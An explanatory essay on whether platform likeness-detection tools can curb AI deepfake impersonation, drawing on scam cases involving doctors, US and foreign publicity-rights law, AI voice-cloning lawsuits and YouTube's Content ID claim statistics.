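# Can platform likeness detection curb AI impersonation?

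## What synthetic impersonation is and how platforms look for it

Synthetic impersonation is the use of AI-made or AI-altered images, video or sound to present a real person as saying or doing something they did not. Newspapers usually call the results deepfakes. Video platforms have begun to look for them with likeness detection, which automatically searches uploads for the faces or voices of people who have enrolled by proving their identity and supplying a reference sample. YouTube runs the best-known tool and models it on Content ID, its automated copyright system. TikTok was testing its own by July 2026, as Priyadarshini reported in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (2026). It is not yet clear whether such tools can reduce impersonation at scale.

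In late 2024, a Facebook advertisement offered people with type 2 diabetes an easier and cheaper way to manage the disease. It linked to a fake video of Jonathan Shaw, deputy director of the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne, talking to the television host Karl Stefanovic. Shaw appeared to say that metformin, a standard diabetes drug, was not enough to control the disease, and that doctors who still prescribed it were "idiots". The video promoted Glyco Balance, a supplement containing cinnamon, berberine and bitter melon. An invented written interview quoted Shaw as claiming that his institute had developed the product with government funds, according to ABC News' *Scammers using AI-generated videos of doctors to peddle supplements* (2024).

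Making such a video takes a laptop and a few dollars. Sanjay Jha, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, worked out the likely method for ABC News' *Deepfake videos of Norman Swan are tricking people into buying unproven supplements* (2025). His example was fake videos of Swan, a broadcaster and physician whose image had helped to sell the same supplement. The scammer takes a real video of the target from a site such as YouTube and loads it into a deepfake program. The program clones the voice from a sample as short as a few seconds, then maps the face frame by frame from various angles. The scammer then types the words the target will speak.

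Patients began ringing the Baker Institute to ask about the new treatment. One of Shaw's long-standing patients asked him during a consultation why he kept prescribing a drug he had called bad on Facebook. Janis, an Adelaide woman who wanted to lose weight, looked Shaw up before buying and found that he was a senior diabetes researcher. Her search made the fake endorsement more convincing because Shaw's reputation was real. The company took more than $300 from her account instead of just over $200, set up a monthly debit she had not agreed to, and sent bottles with about a quarter of the advertised dose.

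The institute reported the video to Meta, which owns Facebook, and Meta took it down nine days after the first report. In *Deepfake technology exploited a well known endocrinologist's trust and authority* (Whitehead, 2025), Shaw says that multiple complaints from multiple people "seemed to do nothing", but that a complaint about intellectual property got the video removed in two or three hours. (Accounts differ on whether the complaint was based on copyright or trademark.) New versions kept appearing, and Shaw estimated that the episode cost the institute more than $10,000 in staff time. A single case cannot show how often complaints fail in this way, but this one shows that a platform can act within hours on a legal claim it is set up to process, even after days of not resolving reports that a video used a man's face to sell a product he had never endorsed.

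### Forms of impersonation

The Shaw video was a scam advertisement that someone paid the platform to show to likely buyers. Other sellers post their fakes for free from ordinary accounts. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) identified a TikTok account that posted conference footage of David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, altered so that he appeared to lecture on the menopause and recommend a probiotic. The video drew more than 365,000 views. Many such accounts linked to one supplement shop, and some of the links contained what looked like referral codes, which shops use to pay outsiders a commission on sales. The shop said it had no connection with the accounts.

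Some fake channels sell no products but build an audience, which can earn them a share of a platform's advertising income. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, found TikTok accounts that posted health advice from AI-generated doctors, most of them with several hundred thousand followers. Two videos on one account had more than 14 million views. Jonathan Jarry, a science communicator at McGill University, told reporters that he had seen many videos fronted by invented doctors. He said some of the people behind them try different characters on different audiences to earn as much as they can (华侨网, *人工智慧深度偽造 魁省名醫兜售產品*, 2026). Likeness detection cannot find invented doctors because there is no real person whose likeness could be enrolled.

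Cloned singing voices raise a different problem, because the singer may object to losing control of the voice even when the song is new and listeners know it is an imitation. YouTube began rolling out a search for imitated singing voices on 4 December 2026. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, explains that the artist decides whether to request removal of a match or leave it up. That choice makes sense for music, since some artists will welcome a tribute, but it would make little sense for the Shaw video.

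Political fakes harm their audience as much as the person shown. Serapio reported in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* (2026) that a McGill University study identified at least 293 social media accounts that used AI-made fakes to spread divisive political content in Canada. The fakes used influencers' faces, so a detection scheme that enrolled only politicians would have missed them. Political fakes are also the kind of impersonation closest to satire, which most platforms protect.

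Fake sexual images harm the people they depict whether or not anyone believes they are real. An "AI-generated" label may protect viewers from a false endorsement, but it doesn't help someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of them. The targets are often private people who have no channel or manager and no reason to have enrolled in likeness detection. When scammers use a cloned voice in a live call or private message to ask a relative or an accounts clerk for money, they upload nothing to a public platform, so a tool that scans uploads cannot detect the scam, however accurate it is.

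### Matching a recording and matching a person

Content ID does copy matching, which means it recognises a known recording when someone uploads it again, even slightly changed. The copyright owner supplies a copy of the audio or video, called a reference. YouTube computes a digital fingerprint (a compact numerical summary) from the reference and compares it with what other users upload. According to YouTube's *What is a reference?*, the system automatically claims a matching video for the owner. A claim is a restriction on the video, and the owner chooses in advance whether to block the video, run advertisements on it and collect the revenue, or just track its audience. YouTube's *How Content ID works* adds that this choice can differ from country to country.

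The underlying question, whether two recordings are the same, usually has a factual answer. A cropped or sped-up copy of a song is still that song, and a person with both files could settle most doubtful cases by listening.

Likeness matching checks whether two recordings are of the same person. For faces, YouTube builds a likeness template, a numerical description of the enrolled person's face, from a short selfie video and footage the person has already uploaded. It then searches each new upload once for that face. YouTube added voice matching in September 2026, as Macdonald reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (2026). The enrolled face may be ten years older in one recording than in the other, or in profile, or badly lit, and strangers can look alike. The comparison therefore produces a degree of resemblance, and somebody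 has to choose the cut-off for a match. A lenient cut-off produces more false matches, which name the wrong person, while a strict one misses more fakes.

The two methods overlap a little, because many fakes start from real footage. A copy matcher that had the conference recording of Taylor-Robinson might have matched the room and lectern behind the altered mouth. YouTube therefore lets enrolled people file a copyright request when a fake reuses their material. But the person in a recording often doesn't own it (a conference organiser or broadcaster may), and the next fake can start from a different clip.

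### Five questions in order

Recognising the person is only the first step in stopping impersonation. A system meant to do that has to answer five questions, each of which depends on the answers to the ones before it.

1. Whose likeness is it? Likeness matching answers this, but only for people who have enrolled. YouTube says in its help pages that it immediately discards the data on every other face.
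2. Is it AI-made? This is the job of a deepfake detector, a classifier that estimates whether media is AI-made or altered and does not need to know who is shown. Neither answer is a safe default. By the estimate of Hany Farid, who specialises in detecting deepfakes, about half of what people widely watch and read online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*.
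3. Is the use forbidden? That depends on law, on platform rules and on what the person has agreed to. YouTube's privacy guidelines, for instance, require a realistic altered or synthetic version of the complainant, and its reviewers also consider whether the video is parody or satire.
4. Will it be removed in time? TikTok first found no violation in the Taylor-Robinson videos, then restricted their reach, and banned the account only about six weeks after he learned of them. Most of the harm from a scam may be done by then.
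5. Will it stay down? Removing one file does not stop the next upload, as the Baker Institute discovered.

Errors accumulate across the five answers. If, for illustration, a system got each one right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would achieve lasting removal of only about 59% of fakes (0.9⁵).

The first answer does little to settle whether a video should come down. If a news broadcaster uploads a real interview in which Shaw explains what metformin does, a good face matcher will correctly identify him. But the footage is not AI-made, no rule forbids it, and removing it would suppress the advice that the fake contradicted. Such matches are common enough that YouTube warns enrolled people that the tool may show them genuine footage of themselves, which they cannot have removed under the privacy rules. Nor could a platform keep fakes down by blocking every later appearance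 of Shaw's face, as it might block copies of a pirated film, because that would remove genuine videos of him too.

If Shaw let a diabetes charity use AI to dub the interview into Vietnamese, reproducing his voice and adjusting his lips, the face matcher would again be right, and a deepfake detector would correctly label the video AI-made. But the use would be permitted because he consented, and no analysis of the video can detect consent given in a contract or an email. Since August 2026, an enrolled person's claim on YouTube can block a video outright, and the uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds, one of which is explicit consent (Rijo, *Likeness detection*, 2026). Social Media Today reports that the uploader must show verified permission from the person depicted. YouTube therefore learns of the consent only if someone makes a claim and the uploader disputes it.

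### The argument from Content ID

The hope that likeness detection can work at scale rests largely on an analogy with Content ID. The reasoning is that Content ID handles copyright at scale and likeness detection works the same way, so it can handle impersonation at scale. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* describes the tool as working "similarly to Content ID, but for likeness", and YouTube elsewhere calls Content ID an "automated, scalable system". But YouTube does not draw the full conclusion itself, and it says in the same announcement that detection does not guarantee removal.

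The analogy has some merit. Shaw heard about his double from patients, and Taylor-Robinson heard from a colleague. Scammers have used the likeness of François Marquis, a Montreal intensive-care chief, to sell health products. He uses no social media and learned of the videos when people called him. None of them could have searched every upload by hand. Likeness detection would help with the first question, because an automatic search would spare victims that work and enrolment would give the platform a complainant whose identity it had already checked.

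The first premise is ambiguous, however, because "handles" could mean that Content ID processes many claims, that the claims are mostly right, or that infringement falls. YouTube also limits Content ID to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users frequently upload, while anyone with a few seconds of recorded speech can be impersonated.

The second premise holds for the matching process (a reference, a scan, a match, a claim) but much less for the people using it. A record company that finds its song in a stranger's video can leave the video up and take the advertising revenue, so many disputes aren't worth pursuing. Diab credits Content ID with turning one of the music industry's biggest worries into a new source of income. But a share of the revenue doesn't help a doctor whose likeness is used to tell patients to stop their medication.

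Substitution may matter even more. A fingerprint hinders someone who wants to pirate a particular film, but a supplement seller can use any trustworthy face. Glyco Balance was sold using the names of Swan, Shaw and, in New Zealand, Professor Sir Jim Mann, whose case the University of Otago made public. If enrolment protected all three, the seller could impersonate another professor. Kathy Sundstrom of IDCARE, an Australian charity that supports scam victims, suggested in 2024 that scammers may already have turned to health professionals to get round Meta's efforts against celebrity scams. Her suggestion is an informed guess, but it shows how likeness detection could protect every enrolled person without much reducing the total amount of fraud.

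Different steps of the argument rely on different kinds of evidence. Legal sources answer the third question, what is forbidden and who may complain, but they provide little evidence of how often people manage to use their rights. YouTube's published figures on Content ID give the volume of claims and disputes. They are a poor guide to accuracy because they don't distinguish uploaders who leave a wrongful claim (a claim against a lawful or permitted video) undisputed from those who had no case. Court records of copyright fraud show that people can abuse an automated claims system and how they do it, but not how common the abuse is.

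Company documents are good evidence of how likeness tools are designed, but weak evidence of how well they work. Laboratory tests measure performance on material whose origin the testers know, while fakes in circulation are compressed, cropped and made with newer generators. Researchers can estimate the number of wrong flags from laboratory error rates and daily uploads, but the estimate is only as reliable as those rates. Victims' cases show where the process broke down for one person, and they lean towards failures because people whose complaints succeed at once seldom contact journalists. Outside audits, in which researchers report a known set of fakes and count what the platform removes and how fast, come closest to measuring the outcome that matters, though only for the platforms and weeks they cover.

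## What rights people have over their face and voice

A platform that removes a video for misusing someone's face is enforcing a right, so it needs to know what that right covers. In the United States, the nearest thing to a general right over one's likeness is the right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their identity, especially commercial ones. It is mostly state law, and the National Law Review notes that there is no federal version. Judges developed much of it long before voice cloning existed, in disputes over chewing gum, a human cannonball and television commercials.

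### How the US right developed

The term "right of publicity" comes from a dispute between two chewing-gum makers. Haelan Laboratories had contracts giving it the exclusive right to use baseball players' photographs to sell gum, and its rival Topps signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player had only a personal right not to have his feelings hurt by the publication of his picture, which he could waive but not transfer to a company. Judge Frank (1953), in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.*, disagreed. He observed that many actors and ballplayers, far from being hurt, "would feel sorely deprived" if nobody paid them to appear in advertisements. He concluded that a person also had a right to sell the exclusive use of his picture, which he called a "right of publicity", and that a company that bought this right could enforce it against competitors.

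The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled on the right of publicity only once, in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). Hugo Zacchini performed a 15-second act in which he was shot from a cannon into a net about 200 feet away. A reporter filmed the whole act at an Ohio county fair after Zacchini had asked him not to, and a television station showed the film on its late news. The court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, did not excuse the station from paying. As in copyright law, it reasoned that people who can watch an act free at home are less willing to pay for it, and that performers need a reason to invest in their acts. The station could still have reported on the act and shown Zacchini's picture. The case is a weak guide to synthetic impersonation because it concerned a genuine film of a whole performance, while a fake shows something the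 person never did.

*Midler* is much closer. In 1985 an advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a Ford commercial, and her manager refused. The agency, which had a licence for the song, hired one of her former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. California's statute did not help Midler, because the voice was Hedwig's. But in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, Judge Noonan (1988) found that she had a claim under the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. His ruling applies only when someone deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. Midler eventually won $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *J385*, a course page on communication law.

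Four years later, the same appeals court went further. Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, which Vanna White hosted. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.*, Judge Goodwin (1992) held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under the California statute. But he allowed her common-law claim because Samsung could appropriate her identity without using her name or face. A jury later awarded her $403,000. Judges who wanted the court to rehear the case objected that the ruling gave famous people ownership of anything that reminded viewers of them.

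Neither advertisement contained the plaintiff's face or voice. A face matcher would have found nothing in the Samsung advertisement, and a good voice matcher might have identified the singer in the other as Hedwig rather than Midler. Californian common law protects whatever makes the public recognise a person, which is broader and vaguer than the measurements in a likeness template.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

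Under California's common law, a plaintiff usually has to show four things, which Goodwin took from an earlier case about Clint Eastwood:

1. The defendant used the plaintiff's identity.
2. The defendant gained an advantage from it, commercial or otherwise.
3. The plaintiff did not consent.
4. The plaintiff suffered an injury as a result.

The state's statute is narrower. It covers the knowing use of a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising and selling.

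New York has no common-law right of privacy, so plaintiffs there rely on two sections of its Civil Rights Law. These forbid using a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, a case about cloned voices, Judge Oetken (2025) explained that "trade" means a use that would draw business to the firm. He also noted that New York courts regularly dismiss claims over fictional characters who only share some of a person's traits, so Vanna White might well have lost there. A New York plaintiff must sue within one year of first publication.

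States also differ in how they protect people's identities after death. California's protection lasts 70 years and Indiana's lasts 100. New York added protection for dead performers in 2021, including against digital replicas. A YouTube video is visible in all of these states, so a platform with a single national rule will be stricter than the law in some states and laxer in others.

### Where free speech limits the right

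The right of publicity has never let people stop others from talking about them. Noonan wrote that a use with an "informative or cultural" purpose is immune, and New York courts do not apply the state's statute to newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. Rosenthal and Werbin, two lawyers who have surveyed the New York cases, write that over several decades courts have interpreted the statute to give similar protection to art, film and parody. Biography is also protected, even when it is partly invented. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television drama in which an actress played her.

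Parody gets less protection inside an advertisement. Samsung argued that its robot was a joke about *Wheel of Fortune*. Goodwin replied that the joke was secondary to the message "buy Samsung VCRs", and that the difference between a parody and a knock-off was "the difference between fun and profit". That oversimplifies the law, since newspapers and comedians also work for profit. Courts generally distinguish between selling a work about someone and using that person to sell something else.

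Cases are harder when the product is also a form of expression. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. The court adapted an idea from copyright law, now known as the transformative-use test. Under this test, a judge decides whether the artist has added enough creative expression to make the work more than a likeness of the celebrity. The court found Saderup's drawing skilful but too literal, and suggested that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of film stars might pass.

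Two federal appeals courts applied the test to video games in 2013. Ryan Hart and Sam Keller had played quarterback for college football teams, and Electronic Arts had put players with their jersey numbers and physical characteristics into its games without paying them. In both cases the majority ruled for the player because the game showed him realistically, doing what he was known for, even though users could alter the avatars. A dissenting judge in each case argued that the court should have considered the creativity of the whole game.

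This disagreement matters for AI video because AI satire usually keeps the face as realistic as possible and puts the joke in the words or the setting, whereas a cartoonist transforms a politician by exaggerating the nose. A judge will find little transformation by looking mainly at the likeness, but may find plenty by looking at the whole video. Other states use different tests. Missouri courts, for example, ask whether the work's main purpose is to exploit the commercial value of someone's identity.

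Transformative use can be a hard defence to win on at the outset of a lawsuit, as an early AI case shows. Kyland Young, a former contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued the company behind Reface, an app that lets users swap their faces into existing clips. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2023, as Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* recounts, and an appeals panel let it continue the next year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024).

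### Whether anyone else should own a person's identity

*Haelan* made the right of publicity valuable by letting people sell it. Madow (1993), in *Private Ownership of Public Image*, complained that the right's supporters showed surprisingly little interest in justifying it. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *The Right of Publicity* (2018) that if identity is property people can transfer outright, a studio, manager or creditor could end up controlling someone's face against that person's wishes. A young performer might sign away that control in a first contract. Rothman would return the right to its roots in privacy, so that it stays with the person it concerns.

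Her worry has some basis in real disputes, although the clearest examples come from trademark law. Oetken cited the case of Jacques Cousteau, the ocean explorer, who had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society before he died. The society later sued to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business, and won. In another case, a judge ordered a social-media influencer to hand her accounts to a company that had bought trademark rights in her name, though an appeals court later overturned part of the ruling.

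Performers' groups reply that actors and singers earn their living partly by licensing their faces and voices, and need a right strong enough for a studio or advertiser to pay for. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has tried to address bad deals by regulating contracts. It sponsored a California law, in force since 2025, that makes some digital-replica clauses unenforceable if they lack a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union negotiating for them.

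Both sides accept that performers should be able to license a replica, so they disagree less than the word "property" suggests. I find Rothman's case against outright transfer stronger, because people can earn the income from a licence without permanently giving up control of their own faces.

The dispute affects likeness detection because enrolment can establish whose face is in the reference video, but not whether that person has since sold the right to object, or whether a company that wants to file claims for them has bought it.

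### How the law has met AI

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say they sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400, to anonymous buyers who assured them the recordings were for internal research or test scripts. They later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They traced the voice to Lovo, a text-to-speech company, which was selling clones of both actors' voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

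Oetken dismissed the actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims in July 2025, but let their claims under New York's Civil Rights Law proceed. He reasoned that the statute protects a person's identity and that the word "voice" is not limited to a particular medium. Lovo's use of invented names did not defeat the claims, because the actors alleged that it had copied their whole voices, not just a trait such as pitch. He also declined to dismiss the claims as too late, because software that keeps producing new clips in someone's voice may be republishing it each time, which could restart the one-year limit.

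Oetken decided only whether the actors would have a case if their allegations were true. No trial followed, because Lovo filed for bankruptcy and Oetken paused the lawsuit in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

David Greene, a former NPR host, has got a little further against Google. He alleges that the male host in Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-like conversations, imitates his voice. Google says it hired a professional actor. In July 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a California court, finding that it concerned Greene's voice and not the copying of his recordings. *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* (Vondran, 2026) reports that the judge compared the case to *Midler*, with AI in place of the sound-alike. In October the state judge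 rejected Google's argument that the complaint was legally insufficient, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026).

Musicians have brought a broader challenge in Massachusetts, a proposed class action accusing Suno, an AI music generator, of exploiting the features that identify them (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). Suno argues that artists' names are shorthand for genres and that nobody owns a style. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss on 25 November 2026, but only because the musicians had just amended their complaint. These rulings show that existing law can apply to AI imitations, but none found an AI company liable.

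Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices as well as real ones, including the kind of imitation that California's statute did not cover in Midler's case. It also applies outside advertising, to people who knowingly make an unauthorised voice or likeness available to the public and to those who distribute tools mainly designed to produce such replicas.

The US Copyright Office recommended a federal law the same month, in the first part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It wanted to protect everyone, famous or not, from the knowing distribution of unauthorised digital replicas. People could license their rights but not sell them outright, which is close to Rothman's position. The office advised against protecting artistic style and wanted courts to weigh free speech case by case. The NO FAKES bill in Congress would create a similar federal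 right.

### Rights in other countries

Japan's courts have also extended publicity rights to voices. Kenjiro Tsuda, an anime actor, sued over a TikTok account that narrated more than 180 videos with what he said was an AI clone of his voice. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court accepted that exploiting the commercial appeal of someone's voice can infringe publicity rights (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). But it dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion because the account had already closed.

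Indian courts have moved faster, usually through temporary orders before any trial. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred named and unnamed defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including with AI. The Bombay High Court gave the singer Arijit Singh similar protection against voice cloning in 2024. These orders can help a celebrity quickly, but courts often issue them without hearing from most of the people they bind.

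In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding protection against realistic digital imitations to copyright law, with exceptions for satire and parody. The draft covered ordinary people as well as performers and was intended to take effect on 31 March 2026.

European data protection law treats a recognisable face or voice as personal data, whether or not it has commercial value, and people can sometimes require others to erase it. The law has exemptions for purely personal activity and for journalism and art. It also places special restrictions on biometric data used to identify people. These data include likeness templates, so a platform needs a legal basis for searching for a likeness as well as for removing content.

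### Five test uploads

Even if a platform had a good face and voice matcher and a deepfake detector that never made a mistake, a US court would still have a lot to decide, as five example uploads show.

The first is a fan film whose makers have cast an AI version of a famous actor in a new science-fiction story and labelled it as unofficial and AI-made. The platform can identify the actor, confirm that the face is synthetic and read the label. But a court would have to decide whether the makers gained an advantage from his identity and whether they had added enough of their own. The new story helps their case, but *Hart* and *Keller* weaken it because the replica is doing what the actor is famous for. The label may not protect them, since Vanna White's publicity claim did not depend on viewers believing that she had endorsed Samsung. That question mattered to her separate claim of false endorsement.

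Suppose a woman who sounds very like a famous singer uploads her own version of one of the singer's songs. The voice matcher finds a strong resemblance, and the detector correctly identifies the voice as human. Copyright law lets her imitate the sound of a recording as closely as she can, provided she has any licence she needs for the song. Under *Midler*, a court would consider whether she was deliberately imitating the singer and whether she was selling a product. If this is her natural singing voice, she has done nothing wrong. Greene's dispute with Google has the same difficulty, because a voice can resemble his whether it came from his broadcasts or from an actor who happens to sound like him.

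Likeness detection can match a real lookalike to a celebrity, but the match doesn't show whether the lookalike is impersonating the celebrity. If a man who resembles a film star reviews lawnmowers under his own name, acting on the false match would remove his own face from his own video. If he poses as the star in an advertisement, the match still names the wrong person, but the star may have a good claim. Oetken drew this distinction in discussing cases brought by Woody Allen and other celebrities, placing the wrong in pretending to be the famous person, not in doing the same work while happening to look like them.

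Detecting that an AI satire uses a government minister's face and fake speech does little to settle whether the minister has a legal claim. A publicity claim would probably fail because the subject is political, even if the channel earns advertising revenue. But a clip that viewers take for a real announcement could raise other claims, such as defamation, and a court would have to consider the context, the wording and what a reasonable viewer would understand. Someone who cuts out the satire's opening joke and uploads the rest may therefore create a different legal case, even though the face is the same.

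The last upload is an advertisement in which an AI replica of an unknown dentist recommends a whitening gel. The law is fairly clear, since the use is commercial and involves no news, art or parody. The New York and California statutes do not require fame. But the dentist has probably not enrolled, so the matcher would find nothing. Even with a match, a court would have to check that she had not agreed to the advertisement, perhaps in a loosely worded marketing contract, and put a value on the harm. Her endorsement has a low market price, however much the fake damages her practice, and California's statute guarantees her only $750 if she cannot prove a larger loss. If the seller had copied only her voice, *Midler* would be of little use, because that ruling concerned widely known singers.

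### Why a face match proves less than a copyright match

In a US copyright case, the plaintiff has to prove that they own the work and that the defendant copied it. A Content ID match is strong evidence of copying, and the reference file is at least some evidence of ownership, though anyone can have a copy of a song they don't own. The uploader may still have a licence or a defence such as fair use. But finding a whole film on a stranger's channel makes infringement considerably more likely, because few strangers have permission to upload one.

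A face match can establish at most the first of the four elements of a publicity claim. It isn't evidence of the other three, because Jonathan Shaw's face would match equally well in a genuine interview, a dub he had authorised and a supplement scam.

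## What Content ID's figures show about automated claims

A Content ID match is good evidence of copying, but the system usually acts on it before anyone has looked at the video. YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over infringing uploads and record labels threatened to sue too (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, 2026). Since 2021 YouTube has published figures on how many claims the system makes and how they end. Likeness detection has no comparable record yet, so Content ID is the best available guide to what automated claims do at scale.

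### How a match becomes a claim

Suppose a travel vlogger leaves 40 seconds of a pop song in a video. The song's record label has given YouTube a reference file and told it which rights the label owns and in which countries. YouTube does not ask when the copyright expires, so owners have to correct the entry themselves once a work enters the public domain.

YouTube compares music fingerprints in two stages. It first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, which lets it detect cover versions. One video can receive several claims because a label may own the recording while a publisher owns the song.

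YouTube then blocks, monetises or tracks the video, depending on the policy the label has chosen. If the vlogger accepts the claim, she can leave it in place or edit the video. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* lists muting the song, cutting the segment and replacing the music, and some channels can share the revenue with the music publisher. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that creators outside the European Economic Area can now also swap a claimed song for an AI-made instrumental. A successful edit clears the claim without anyone deciding whether it was correct.

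If the vlogger has a licence for the song, she can dispute the claim. Her dispute goes to the label, which has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a legal request for YouTube to remove the video, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. If the label does nothing, the claim expires. YouTube holds the video's advertising income during the dispute and later pays it to whoever wins.

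If the label reinstates the claim, the vlogger can appeal. The label then has seven days to drop the claim or file a removal request. If it does neither, the claim ends, as before. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* explains that some uploaders of blocked videos can skip the initial dispute and go straight to this faster stage.

If the label files a valid removal request, YouTube takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the channel. The vlogger can lose her account after repeated strikes. She can still file a counter notification, a legal request to restore the video. The label then has 10 business days to show that it has gone to court, or YouTube puts the video back. YouTube says it cannot settle who owns a work or whether a licence is valid because it is "not a court of law". The claimant therefore makes the first decision on a disputed claim.

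### Who can make automatic claims

In 2025, 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID and 4,454 used it, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Those who used it accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube, averaging about 560,000 claims each. Another 295,531 people and companies requested removals through the public web form, and 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies but leaves the user to decide what to do about each one.

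YouTube restricts access to Content ID mainly because one faulty reference file can generate claims against thousands of videos, whereas a web-form request affects one video or a handful. A reference can be faulty without any dishonesty. In one of YouTube's examples, a talk show supplies a whole episode as a reference, including a clip from a film that a guest is promoting. Content ID may then claim the filmmaker's own upload on behalf of the talk show. YouTube has a team that looks for suspect references, and removing a reference releases every claim that depended on it.

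Restricted access leaves out many smaller owners. Independent musicians often reach Content ID through a distributor or a rights-management firm, which takes a fee or a share of the income. Some don't take part because they can't get access or expect to earn too little to justify the cost. A likeness tool cannot rely on restricted access as a safeguard, because scammers can impersonate almost anyone.

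### What YouTube has counted

YouTube's reports count claims, not videos. The figures below come from those reports, with those for 2024 and 2025 taken from TorrentFreak's coverage of them. The first two rows each cover half a year. The last column is the number of disputes multiplied by the uploaders' success rate.

| Period | Claims | Disputed | Disputes resolved for the uploader | Claims reversed |
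|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 722 million | 3.7 million (0.5%) | 60% | 2.2 million |
| July–December 2023 | 1.02 billion | 4.2 million (0.41%) | 66% | 2.8 million |
| 2024 | 2.2 billion | about 12 million (0.54%) | over 65% | about 8 million |
| 2025 | 2.5 billion | 12.8 million (0.51%) | 67% | 8.7 million |

The 2025 total was 14% higher than the year before. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims and won 67.42% of those disputes, so claimants gave up about 8.66 million claims, or 0.35% of all claims and roughly 24,000 a day. Successful appeals add a few more reversals. In the second half of 2023, for which YouTube published a full breakdown, they added 97,175 to the 2,775,188 from first disputes.

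The 2024 dispute rate in the table covers only automated claims. Some owners can also search YouTube and claim videos that the system missed. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of these manual claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. YouTube found a similar gap between manual and automated claims in 2023 and attributed it to years of tuning its automated tools. That may be part of the reason, but manual claims also cover different videos, which the system sometimes failed to match because the borrowed passage was very short. Short excerpts are more likely to qualify as fair use, so uploaders would probably dispute more manual claims even if people and software were equally careful.

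A count of claims also doesn't measure how much the system missed. In 2025 the research firm Adalytics found pirated films and television programmes on YouTube with more than 250 million views between them. One was Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*, which over 200,000 people had watched there around the time of its release. A YouTube spokesperson replied that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in the past year, according to TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows*. That figure actually counts claims, and a single video can have several. A system can make billions of claims and still miss a great deal, so researchers would need to know the total number of infringing uploads to judge its coverage.

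### Why the reversal rate is not an error rate

YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) presented the low number of disputes alongside the claim that its tools balance the needs of creators, owners and viewers. In a later report, YouTube argued that although disputes are rare, the process gives "real recourse" to uploaders who believe they have the right to use the material. The figures do not support the conclusion that Content ID is wrong about 0.35% of the time, as a short calculation shows.

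Let *w* be the share of all claims that are wrongful, and *s* the share of wrongful claims that uploaders manage to reverse. If claimants only ever give up wrongful claims, the reversal rate is:

*w* × *s* = 0.35%

If uploaders got every wrongful claim reversed, *s* would be 100% and 0.35% of claims would be wrongful. If they got one in ten reversed, the wrongful share would be 3.5%, and if they got one in a hundred reversed, it would be 35%. YouTube's reports give the product of *s* and the wrongful share, but neither number separately. The wrongful share could also be below 0.35%, because claimants may give up some correct claims.

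YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant releases the claim or fails to answer within 30 days. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study by Berkowitz (2023) of 29 disputed claims, all of which ended in the uploader's favour. The claimants explicitly released eight and let the other 21 expire. An owner who lets a claim expire may have realised that it was wrong, or may have decided that a few cents of advertising income weren't worth an employee's time. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube’s Copyright Transparency Report* also doubted that a result should count as "in favor" of the uploader if it takes 30 days to arrive.

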